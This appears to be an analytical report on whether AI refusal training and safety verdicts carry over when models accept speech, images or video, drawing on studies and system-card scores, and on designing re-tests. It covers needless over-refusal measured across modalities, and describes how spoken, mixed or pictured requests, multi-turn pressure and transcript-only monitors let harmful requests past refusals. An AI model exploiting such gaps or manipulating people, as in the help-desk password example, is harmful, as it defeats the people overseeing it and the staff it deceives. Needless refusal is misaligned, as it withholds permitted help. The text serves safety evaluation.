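It is also unclear whether GPT-Live-1 received audio or only transcripts in the test with user recordings. OpenAI describes the procedure as "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". If the model received only the transcript, the test measured how it responds to transcribed speech, with no noise, tone or mishearing. If it received the recording and OpenAI used the transcript for something else, such as grading, the result is much better evidence of how the model handles spoken requests.

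Models can treat a recording and its transcript differently. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o recordings with text that contradicted them, and it followed the text 23.2% of the time. When they replaced each recording with its transcript, the figure fell to 0.9%. For Gemini, the figures were 16.6% and 1.6%. The study was not about harmful requests, but it is a good reason not to use transcripts in place of audio.

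OpenAI specifies that the model received the synthetic prompts as audio. The real requests used in the other test may not have been given as audio, so the synthetic scores are safer to rely on. But OpenAI warns that good results on such clearly constructed risks may not carry over to real use, where people are more ambiguous and persistent and have longer conversations.

Neither test included the same prompts in text, so the scores can't be used to measure how much safety is lost when requests are spoken. Both tests also ran with delegation switched on, so some of the safe answers may be due to GPT-5.5.

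Internal and external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, also attacked OpenAI's models in several languages with the surrounding filters and monitors switched off. They began before the models had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The models already handled voice cloning and impersonation acceptably. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it gives no success rates. The subjects it names include scams and audio disturbances, which had caused trouble with GPT-4o, but not biology or hacking.

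### The same request, typed and spoken

Several academic teams have compared how safely models answer written and spoken requests, a comparison that is missing for GPT-Live-1. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 520 harmful written requests and 8,320 spoken versions of them. The spoken versions used six emotional tones but kept the words and the speaker's characteristics the same. An answer counted as unsafe if it followed the request and contained harmful information. On average, six models were less safe when the requests were spoken, and four were safer. The table shows six of the ten.

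| Model | Unsafe answers, typed | Unsafe answers, spoken (average) | Unsafe answers, worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 73.6% | 81.0% |

No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, and the strongest expression of an emotion was often not the worst. A developer therefore can't test one "difficult" tone and assume the others are safer. For most of these models, however, the speaker's emotion mattered far less than which model was used.

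The study also shows why counting refusals can mislead. SALMONN 7B, a smaller relative of the last model in the table, failed to refuse 20% of typed requests and 87% of spoken ones, but its rate of unsafe answers rose only from 24% to 28%. It evidently answered many spoken requests without either refusing or giving harmful help, though a more capable model with the same refusal problem would be more dangerous.

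Newer models refuse plainly harmful spoken requests about as often as typed ones, according to *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight model variants in English and Chinese. When no one tried to trick them, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests. In English, Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed requests and 92.1% of spoken ones. Sustained pressure over several turns made refusals less frequent in both forms, and somewhat more so in text. The researchers attribute the larger drop in text to the models' tendency to give longer, more detailed answers in writing.

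Requests involving passwords, account numbers and similar secrets were an exception for Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of cases with clear speech. The open models disclosed them slightly less often in speech than in text, but the rates were high in both. So a good average refusal score for spoken requests doesn't mean that every kind of refusal has carried over. A company planning to let a voice agent handle login details would need to test separately whether the agent discloses them.

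*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models using real voices, with less reassuring results. Fifty-two researchers recorded or wrote requests in five European languages, some asking for help with crimes, weapons or drugs and others expressing stereotypes. Speech generally produced more unsafe or borderline answers than text, with rates of 10% to 44% depending on the model.

Part of that difference may come from the experiment's design. In the speech condition, people said the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question, while in the text condition the whole request was in one message. Splitting a request could make it harder to recognise as harmful even if both halves were in writing. Another test avoided this problem by keeping the whole request in text and adding only a recording of silence or background noise. The recording made most of the open models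 less safe, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral.

The two studies may have reached different results because *RedVox* combined speech and text in one request, while *VoxSafeBench* compared matched text and speech. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested both arrangements. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 6.2% of requests in speech alone, 10.9% in text alone and 28.1% when a spoken question came with a typed instruction. Qwen2.5-Omni did not follow this pattern, so mixing is not always worse. But many voice products let people type and talk in the same conversation, and a test of speech alone could miss the kind of request they handle least safely.

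The difference between typed and spoken requests doesn't seem to disappear when the assistant also receives video. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants on first-person video with either a typed or a spoken question. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni generally understood the safety issue better when the question was typed. Speech reduced understanding relatively little in the closed commercial models.

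### Language, accent and accidental safety

The models that Savoldi and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. These figures combine typed and spoken requests, so the difference isn't specific to speech. The difference still matters for voice products because their makers seldom check for it. Of 38 speech models whose documentation the team reviewed, only three had a safety evaluation in a language other than English.

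Accent made less difference. Gaps between native and non-native English speakers were negligible or small in seven of the eight models, though only 18 people recorded the English requests. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave them a harmless answer to a different question.

GPT-realtime-2 was also the safest model overall, giving unsafe answers to only about 1% of requests. But in another 9.9% of cases, its answer was safe only because it had misunderstood the request. If a later version understands those requests, it will refuse some but may comply with others, so its safety score could fall as its understanding of speech improves. A team that wants to reuse a refusal score should therefore find out how many of the safe answers were real refusals.

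### Why a refusal may not carry over

Many speech models reuse a text model that has already had safety training. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, and an adapter converts these into a form the text model can process. If a harmful request puts the text model into nearly the same internal state whether it is spoken or typed, a model that refuses the typed version should also refuse the spoken one. The model may answer, however, if the spoken version leads to a state that refusal training never shaped.

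Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, examined which parts of five audio language models their refusals depend on. They interfered with the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, one location at a time, and scored how strongly the model leaned towards opening with a refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the score started at 6.85. Interfering in a middle layer of the text model lowered it by 7.10, compared with 0.013 for interfering where the audio enters. The signal identified from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as the signal identified from speech.

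That is good evidence that these models inherit most of their refusals from the text model, which would explain why refusals often carry over. It also means a text model with weak refusals will probably pass on that weakness. One candidate for the study refused almost nothing in speech, so Foo and Lee excluded it.

However, safety training doesn't carry over perfectly from text to speech. The signal taken from speech had only 73% of the expected effect on typed requests. All the main recordings were also word-for-word readings by a synthetic voice, so the models may have been producing something like an internal transcript, which could be harder with a mumbled or interrupted request. Part of the measured effect also came from the wording of the harmless comparison questions. With more natural questions, the effect fell from 7.10 to 1.79.

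*Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect safety training to carry over imperfectly from text to speech. In a model's deeper layers, the internal representations of speech and text grow more similar in direction but less similar in magnitude. Their similarity strongly predicts how much worse the model performs on speech than on text. The study measured ordinary performance, not refusals, but safety training acts on the same internal states.

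Training a text model to accept sound can also damage the safety it already had. One precaution is to leave the text model untouched and train only the parts around it. DeSTA2.5-Audio works this way and also gives its text model a transcript. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it was safer when requests were spoken than when they were written. This is weak evidence for the precaution, because Qwen2.5-Omni has a different design and gave even fewer unsafe answers.

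The findings on adapters may not apply to GPT-4o. It is a single network for text, images and sound, so it has no separate text model whose refusals it could inherit. OpenAI gave GPT-4o safety training in audio as well.

When Marlow runs in a speech-to-text chain, the original text model receives ordinary text, so its refusals should work unless the transcription is wrong. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that such chains accumulate transcription errors and lose the speaker's tone. Marlow Voice avoids that loss, but its refusals must still work after a change to the model itself. A good result for one version is therefore limited evidence about the other.

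### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI's moderation filter for GPT-4o runs on transcripts of what the user and the model say. This works if the danger is in the words, as it usually is in biology and cybersecurity. A dangerous laboratory protocol, for example, is just as dangerous whatever the speaker's tone. The main weakness in those areas is a faulty transcript, as with Marlow's biology filter.

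In other cases, the words are harmless but the sound should change the answer. Wang and colleagues used a child's voice to ask GPT-4o-Audio questions such as how to use a power drill. The safe response was to notice the child and suggest help from an adult, but the model answered every question as if an adult had asked. A filter that reads only the words could not correct this, because the transcript is the same for a child and an adult.

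The models could often detect the difference between speakers. When researchers asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.1% of the time. Yet it took the child's voice into account in only 39.5% of its answers to the original questions, although the researchers had reminded the models beforehand that the speaker and the surroundings might matter. When the prompt stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the figure rose to 85.0%. The model could usually give a safe answer when told the speaker was a child, but detecting the child's voice did not reliably lead it to one.

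The same problem can affect a model's spoken replies. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes replies whose words directed people to support or avoided encouraging a personal bond. A reviewer reading only the transcript would score these replies as safe, but the voice became quicker, lower and softer as they were spoken, and listeners noticed.

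Sounds like these matter most to a catastrophic-risk verdict when the harm involves deceiving or manipulating someone. If Marlow Voice phones a help desk and politely asks for a new password while sounding close to tears, the transcript contains only the polite request. GPT-Live's monitors can steer a reply, play a spoken warning or end a call, but OpenAI has not specified whether they analyse the sound or only the words.

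### Training for speech and its cost in needless refusals

The obvious remedy is to repeat the safety training in audio. Microsoft did this for Phi-4-Multimodal by converting its written safety data to speech (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025), but it did not train the model against attacks specific to audio. In the later tests by Savoldi and colleagues, the model still gave unsafe or borderline answers in up to 44% of cases. It might have done worse without the training, and many of the borderline answers concerned stereotypes. Even so, a developer's statement that it safety-trained a model on speech is little evidence of how well the training worked.

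Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of training and measured how often each led a model to refuse harmless questions. The table shows their results for Qwen-Audio, an early model with poor safety, when a spoken question came with a typed instruction.

| Extra safety training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 1.1% |
| Imitating complete safe answers | 24.9% | 0.4% |
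| Learning how to begin a reply, with unrelated harmless questions | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| Learning how to begin a reply, with closely matched harmless questions | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Learning to refuse even after an answer has begun | 0.3% | 85.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal states directly | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The fifth method nearly eliminated harmful answers but made the model almost useless. The third and fourth methods differ only in their harmless examples. For the fourth, the researchers changed a few words in each harmful question to make it harmless, so the model had to learn more than a list of alarming words. *SARSteer* (2025) describes spoken question pairs of the same kind for testing other defences.

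The last method, which the team developed, moves the internal states produced by harmful spoken questions towards states that lead to a refusal, and keeps the states produced by harmless questions away from them. Across three models, it raised needless refusals by an average of only 0.88 percentage points, and the training took about 35 minutes on two processors. The researchers tested it on plain harmful questions and acknowledge that deliberate attacks through audio may still work.

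One kind of safety training, in which the model learns to imitate complete safe answers, halved Qwen-Audio's rate of harmful answers but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 10% to 34%. A company that gives Marlow Voice extra safety training would therefore have to retest its refusals afterwards, including on the typed requests that Marlow used to handle well.

Needless refusals are also harder to measure in speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) includes requests that sound harmful from the words alone but are clearly innocent when heard with the background sound, such as an emergency response under way. Converting harmless questions from a written test into speech can't show whether a model takes such sounds into account. A voice assistant that refuses too readily could fail to help people in these situations.

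OpenAI published GPT-4o's safety scores along with scores for whether it wrongly refused harmless requests, which makes the result convincing within its limits. For GPT-Live-1, OpenAI published only the safety scores, so some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour could have come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

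## Whether safety training holds when a request comes as an image or video

A spoken request consists of words, so a model can turn it into something close to the typed version. An image can contain words too, but it can also show the harmful part of a request without naming it. In a recent comparison, open models refused harmful requests written inside an image nearly as often as typed ones, but much less often when a picture showed the activity instead.

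### Typed requests, written images and pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They presented each of 472 harmful requests in several ways. In one version, they typed the request. In another, they showed the request as text in an image and typed only a neutral question, the same for every image, about how to do what the image showed. In a third, they kept the question but replaced the text in the image with a picture of the subject. The table shows how often each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

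| Model | Typed request | Request written in an image | Picture of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
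| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

On average, the models failed to refuse about 7% of typed requests, 12% of requests written in an image and 35% of requests shown as a picture. The 35% figure probably overstates the danger, because pictures can be ambiguous. A model that takes a scene for a school chemistry lesson and lists the steps counts as failing to refuse, even though it hasn't helped an attacker. The judge recorded only whether the model refused, so the results don't show how many of the other answers were harmful.

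The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B show the risk of reusing a refusal score. Their scores differ by about one point on typed requests but by 43 points on pictures. The thinking version may have reasoned that many of the pictures had an innocent meaning, which would make the gap less worrying. Still, a team that added reasoning to a tested model and checked only typed requests would have seen almost no change.

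The typed words usually affected refusals more than the picture did. When the typed request was harmful, adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by five points or less in seven of the ten models. Of the other three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V refused less often with the picture, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often.

### How far safety learned from text reaches images

To find out why, Li and colleagues searched each model for the neurons that its refusals of typed requests depend on. They found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting these neurons to their usual values on harmless requests cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points, and also reduced refusals when the input included an image. The same search using images found at most nine neurons in any model, and disabling those made no consistent difference.

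The mechanism that makes a model refuse typed requests also seems to produce most refusals when a request includes an image. It can work well on writing in an image, because the model reads the words and then treats them much like typed ones. Similarly, Foo and Lee found that in audio models, the refusal signal identified from typed requests worked almost as well on spoken ones. A picture without words gives the mechanism less information it can use.

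This supports the view that safety training on text carries over to image inputs, but does not prove it. The experiment located a mechanism but did not test how the models acquired it. The models' developers may also have used images in safety training. A direct test would be to give a copy of a vision-language model extra safety training using only text, then compare how the copy and the original respond to images.

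Extending the protection to pictures may also take more than a few extra examples. Li and colleagues needed about five directions in a model's internal activity to describe the difference between harmful and harmless text, but at least 50 for images. This was true both of text models with vision added later and of models released as natively multimodal, so building a model to handle images from the start doesn't seem to remove the problem.

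### What a blank image does

Some models become more cautious whenever a request includes an image, whatever the image contains, which complicates comparisons between text and images. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 100 neutral requests and 100 that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as innocent questions about privacy or violence. They sent each request with and without a blank white picture. The table shows the share refused without the picture, then with it.

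| Model | Neutral requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The blank picture had some benefit, since it also reduced compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. But the effect varied with the colour and size of the blank, and telling the three affected models to ignore the picture reduced the effect by only 6 to 12 points. Qwen3-VL-8B became about 30 points more likely to refuse even when the researchers ran it themselves with no filter, so a company's outer filter can't be the whole cause. Three other open models showed no such effect.

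This could easily mislead a team testing Marlow Vision, a version of Marlow that accepts images. Suppose Marlow refuses 90% of harmful typed requests, and Marlow Vision refuses 92% of them when they are in a photo and 97% when they are typed and sent with a blank picture. Safety seems to have carried over if the team compares only the first two figures, but moving the request from the text into the photo lowered the refusal rate by five points. The team would miss that drop because Marlow Vision refuses more often when any picture is attached. That increase varies with something as irrelevant as the size of the picture, so the team shouldn't rely on it.

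As with speech, a safety score for images needs a matching score for harmless requests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) measures both, using images that contain either harmful or harmless written instructions, always with the same typed prompt.

### When neither the text nor the image is harmful

Some requests become harmful only when the model combines the text with the image. Suppose someone types "How do I grow more of this?" and attaches a photo of a labelled laboratory dish. Either could be harmless on its own. Whether Marlow Vision should answer depends on the organism named on the label.

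Li and colleagues' neutral question comes close to this case because its wording was harmless. But the researchers chose pictures with harmful subjects, so the model had at least one warning sign. With the laboratory dish, it has none until it connects the question with the label. The model may therefore refuse less reliably here than the 65% average for pictures suggests, although neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such pairs.

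A model that reads images poorly may be safe here by accident, as GPT-realtime-2 sometimes was when it misunderstood speech. If it can't read the label in an image, it gives only general advice about growing bacteria. An upgrade that lets it read small print could make its answers more dangerous.

Refusal rates also depend on the task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary questions about an image with requests to locate something in it. Every model refused harmful requests substantially less often when asked to locate something, on all three test sets, which ranged from 164 to 14,578 items. An agent that works from screenshots constantly has to locate buttons and text boxes, so refusal scores from a question-and-answer test may overstate its safety.

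Adding a safety instruction to the prompt produced limited and inconsistent gains. With one such instruction, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless questions in one of the sets.

### Video

The two studies that compared text with images did not use video. *Safety for Whom?* used video, but it compared typed questions with spoken ones. Good results on still images are useful evidence about individual video frames, but they don't cover what happens over time.

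The purpose of an activity may become clear only gradually. A novice wearing smart glasses might ask Marlow Vision to check each step of a procedure. The first nine steps could be routine laboratory work, until a label that comes into view at the tenth shows that the organism is dangerous. In a typed conversation, the user would probably have had to name the organism to get useful advice. In a video call, the model may help with nine steps before it has any reason to refuse, and then it has to stop in the middle of the task.

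The glasses may also miss the label. If they send one frame per second to save computing power, a label visible for half a second may never reach the model, and safety training can't make the model respond to something it didn't receive. A team that already has still-image scores for Marlow Vision would therefore learn more from a few long recordings than from another thousand photos.

### How learning to see can weaken refusals in plain text

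Adding vision can also make a model less safe on text-only requests. Developers usually attach an image encoder to a text model that has already had safety training, then train the combination on questions about pictures with helpful answers. Hardly any of those questions call for a refusal, so the model is trained almost entirely to answer. If this training changes the text model's weights, it can weaken the refusal behavior the model learned earlier.

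The concern began with text-only models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the person doing it doesn't mean to.

Researchers soon found the same thing in vision models. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) used only text prompts to compare Vicuna, a text model, with LLaVA, a vision model made from it.

| Test | Vicuna 7B | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 7B, trained with LoRA |
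|---|---|---|---|
| Followed plainly harmful requests | 3.3% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Gave unsafe answers on XSTest | 9.5% | 26.5% | 31.0% |
| Answered harmless questions on XSTest | 74.0% | 91.2% | 88.0% |

XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Its results show that LLaVA had become more willing to answer in general, including many harmless questions that Vicuna had wrongly refused. Users would probably welcome answers to those harmless questions. But nobody had decided to accept more unsafe answers in exchange, and a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have counted the whole change as an improvement.

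Removing harmful examples from the image training data was not enough to prevent the damage, which fits the idea that harmless examples cause much of it. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, did worse than ordinary training. The added weights still change how the model responds to text, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee that safety training will hold.

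*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found that training on images made three other vision models more likely to give harmful answers than the text models they were built on, with or without a deliberate attack. The tests were only in English, and the models' makers had not fully disclosed how they trained them.

All of these models are old. In Li and colleagues' newer group, eight of the ten models refused more than 90% of typed requests, so a vision model can refuse well. Those scores don't show how much safety each model lost when it was trained to process images, because the study did not include the text models that some of them were built from. The concern now also extends to agents, as the title of *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) shows.

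The usual fix is to train the model on safety examples that include images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* assembled a set for this purpose. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes a less direct approach, training a model on threat-related images to give it a more safety-minded character. It criticises a third approach, adding defensive instructions to each prompt, for producing rigid refusals.

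If the company trained only Marlow Vision's image encoder and the encoder's connection to the text model, a typed request without an image goes through the same calculation as before, so Marlow's text refusals carry over. If the company trained the text model or added LoRA weights to it, it has to test typed requests again as well as images.

### OpenAI's image scores

OpenAI regularly publishes results for the models that people use. Its image test uses forbidden requests that combine text with an image, and the score is the share of answers that are not unsafe. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the requests have writing in the image, or how many are harmful only when the text and image are combined.

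OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on self-harm requests with images but was generally on par with it in the rest of the image test.

Text tests would not have revealed this problem, because the update weakened different refusals in text than in images. On OpenAI's difficult written conversations, the updated model did slightly worse than before on harassment, hate and sexual content, but OpenAI reported no such decline on self-harm.

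In July 2026, OpenAI reported nearly equal scores on self-harm images for GPT-5.1 Thinking (0.984) and GPT-5.2 Thinking (0.986). The company uses recent versions of older models for such comparisons, so the GPT-5.1 score may not apply to the version it released in November.

The July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna differ more than their shared names suggest.

| Requests with images | Sol, July | Sol, August | Luna, July | Luna, August |
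|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Extremism | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm | 0.989 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| Erotic content | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.994 |

On self-harm, Sol gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of the requests in July and 7.7% in August. Its scores on OpenAI's written self-harm conversations differed much less, 0.945 against 0.934. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, so less reasoning may explain part of the decline in safety. OpenAI also cautions against close comparisons between system cards, since its test sets and grading change. Within the August card, Sol was on par with the model it replaced, and several earlier quick-answer models had scored below 0.9 on self-harm. The weakness therefore seems to be common to quick-answer models rather than the result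 of one bad update.

OpenAI reported in September that, within the GPT-6 family, Astra's image results were generally better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a decline on hate that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and significantly better on erotic content. OpenAI updated both GPT-6 models in October, so the September results describe older versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has its own section on vision.

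These scores count only unsafe answers. If an OpenAI model reacts to attachments the way GPT-4o mini reacted to a blank picture, a good score may come partly from refusing borderline requests of every kind.

### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

None of the four categories in OpenAI's 2026 image tables for GPT-5.6 is biology or cybersecurity. Earlier tables included two somewhat more relevant categories, illicit content and attack planning. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores on these of 98.8% and 100% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 94.6% and 95.6% for GPT-4o. Even these categories would mix requests about pathogens with requests about many lesser crimes.

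OpenAI tests refusals in the catastrophic-risk areas separately. On a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to get around refusals, Astra refused 97.3% in high-risk biology and 91.5% in cybersecurity, while GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8% and 87.5%. OpenAI doesn't mention images in its description of this test. Its reported results therefore show how Luna handles an erotic picture and a hostile question about biology, but not a hostile question about biology that depends on a picture.

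The everyday scores can't fill that gap, because refusals can weaken in one subject without weakening in others. GPT-5.1 Thinking got worse on self-harm images while staying generally on par in the rest of the image test. The missing combination is also realistic, because these models can make good use of laboratory images. GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% on OpenAI's image-based virology questions, well above the 31% that the company treats as a sign of High capability.

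OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations also wouldn't show whether safety training holds for image or video requests. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to estimate how often it would break the rules, but it left out every conversation that included more than text.

The other safeguards reduce the risk to some extent. A filter that reads only the model's answers should work as well as before, because the answers are still text even when the request is a picture. But a filter that judges the question and answer together misses any part of the question that was in the picture. Classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity may also have trouble, since Li and colleagues found that harmful pictures leave a much more diffuse trace there than harmful words do.

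Marlow is rated High in biology, so its verdict depends on these layers. Suppose it refuses 99% of dangerous typed requests and the answer filter stops 95% of the rest, so 0.05% succeed. If Marlow Vision refuses only 90% of dangerous requests that depend on a picture, and the filter works as well as before, 0.5% succeed, which is ten times as many. The everyday image scores would not have shown this increase.

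## Designing the re-test that would justify carrying a verdict over

To reuse a verdict, a developer needs results on the dangerous subjects themselves, with requests in the form that users of the new product will send. Getting them takes much less work than testing from scratch, because the parent's tests supply most of the questions and the scores to compare with. The steps are:

1. List everything that changed between the tested parent and the new product.
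2. Work out which routes to serious harm the changes could affect.
3. Choose capability tests and safeguard tests for those routes.
4. Fix the margins and the rule for deciding before seeing any results.
5. Run the same items in the old and new modalities, both on the product that customers will get and on a version trained not to refuse.
6. Decide separately for each area of risk.

For example, Marlow Voice's parent model, Marlow, scored 48 in cybersecurity, below the High threshold of 60, and is already rated High in biology.

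### From the list of changes to the tests

A list of changes that says only "we added voice" is too short. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case define the model, the software around it, its tools and the environment it runs in, along with the conditions under which the argument stops holding. A list of changes for Marlow Voice that follows this pattern has at least four entries.

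| What changed | Route to harm it could affect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained the weights on speech | Any route, since the model itself is different | A sample of Marlow's intrusion tasks, with refusals removed |
| Customers can connect the model to telephone lines | Talking an employee into giving up a password | Simulated help-desk calls with people who have agreed to take part |
| The biology filter reads transcripts instead of typed messages | Getting help with a pathogen | The same dangerous requests typed and spoken, with the filter on |
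| The model reasons less so that it can answer quickly | Any request that it should refuse | The same requests at every reasoning setting on offer |

Only changes that could affect the verdict need tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends linking each change to the claims and tests it affects instead of recertifying the whole system. A minor update may need a few targeted tests, while a change in what the robot can physically do may need a new evaluation. The hypothetical developer in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) runs light tests after each stage of later training and before giving a model new tools. On that schedule, Marlow Voice would take its help-desk test before any customer could connect it to a telephone.

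Testers can't carry out a real attack, so they use what *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls proxy tasks, which are practical to run and track the dangerous ability. A proxy task is adequate only if a model that fails it couldn't carry out the attack. If Marlow Voice fails to fool five security specialists who expect a trick, it might still fool a tired employee at the end of a shift.

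### Three different questions

A re-test can answer three questions, and developers easily confuse them.

**Is the new version's capability below the threshold?** Suppose the intrusion test has 100 tasks and Marlow Voice, with its refusals removed, solves 43. A different 100 tasks might have given a higher score, so the company calculates an upper limit, using a method whose limits lie above the true value 95% of the time:

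0.43 + 1.645 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.51

The limit of 51% is about nine points below the threshold of 60%, which leaves a margin for prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of.

**Is it no more capable than the parent?** This question matters when the company can't practically repeat the tests that define the threshold, such as a supervised attack on a real browser. Suppose Marlow Voice solves 6 tasks that Marlow failed and fails 11 that Marlow solved. It is then five points behind, and the same kind of calculation rules out a true lead of more than about two points. This result supports carrying over Marlow's verdict only if that verdict was correct.

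**Are its safeguards no worse than the parent's?** In biology this is the main question, since Marlow's capability is already High. But "no worse" is reassuring only if the parent's safeguards were good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) aims to show that a model with its safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen level. A comparison with the parent can replace that argument only if someone has already made it for the parent.

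Testers need a version of the model without refusals to answer the first two questions, and the finished product, with its filters, monitors and any background model switched on, to answer the third. It is also worth running the safeguard test once with the outer filters off, since a strong filter can hide that the model behind it has stopped refusing.

### Turning written tests into speech

For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted written prompts to speech and graded transcripts of the answers. This is an easy way to get matched items, because the words are the same in both modalities. OpenAI described three limits of this method, and each has at least a partial remedy.

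Equations, computer code and anything that depends on layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left such items out or rewrote them when converting the test to speech, reasoning that people were unlikely to speak them to a voice assistant. That is sensible for ordinary users, but an attacker could paste in the code and ask the question aloud if the product allows both. The re-test should therefore include mixed requests. The model may also answer wrongly because the speech generator garbled the question. Before the test is run, someone should listen to a sample of the audio and check that the names of organisms and software are spoken correctly.

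OpenAI's second worry was that synthetic voices don't represent real users. It tested a range of accents, but not differences in intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. Testers can address this by recording people, preferably asking in their own words instead of reading a script. To keep the items matched, a person can carefully transcribe each recording and type the transcript into the parent. Testers can then mix the same street or laboratory noise into each recording at a few fixed volumes, so that the versions differ only in noise. They can also script interruptions, such as cutting in just as the model starts to refuse and repeating the request. OpenAI published no rates for noise or interruptions, so this part of the test would give outsiders figures they don't yet have.

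Transcripts also miss sounds in the model's answers, such as sound effects or an unexpected voice. OpenAI's detector for unapproved voices covers part of this gap, but people should also listen to a sample of the answers. This is especially important where tone is part of the danger, as when Marlow Voice pleads with a help desk.

Converted test sets consist largely of single requests, but people talk to voice assistants at length. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4o began with ten people making single requests to an early version and ended with 65 people holding real-time conversations in the iPhone app. A re-test could include longer conversations on a smaller scale by spreading a dangerous request over ten turns, once typed and once spoken.

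Some tasks, such as a phone call to a help desk or live advice to someone at a laboratory bench, have no written original to convert. These native tasks may have no parent score to match, so the company has to judge the result against a threshold or against what people achieve on the same task.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the company asks Marlow Voice 100 dangerous questions in speech and 100 in text and finds no statistically significant difference, that result alone doesn't show that the safeguards carried over. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. If the company used that few, refusals could fall by ten percentage points and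 it could still report no change.

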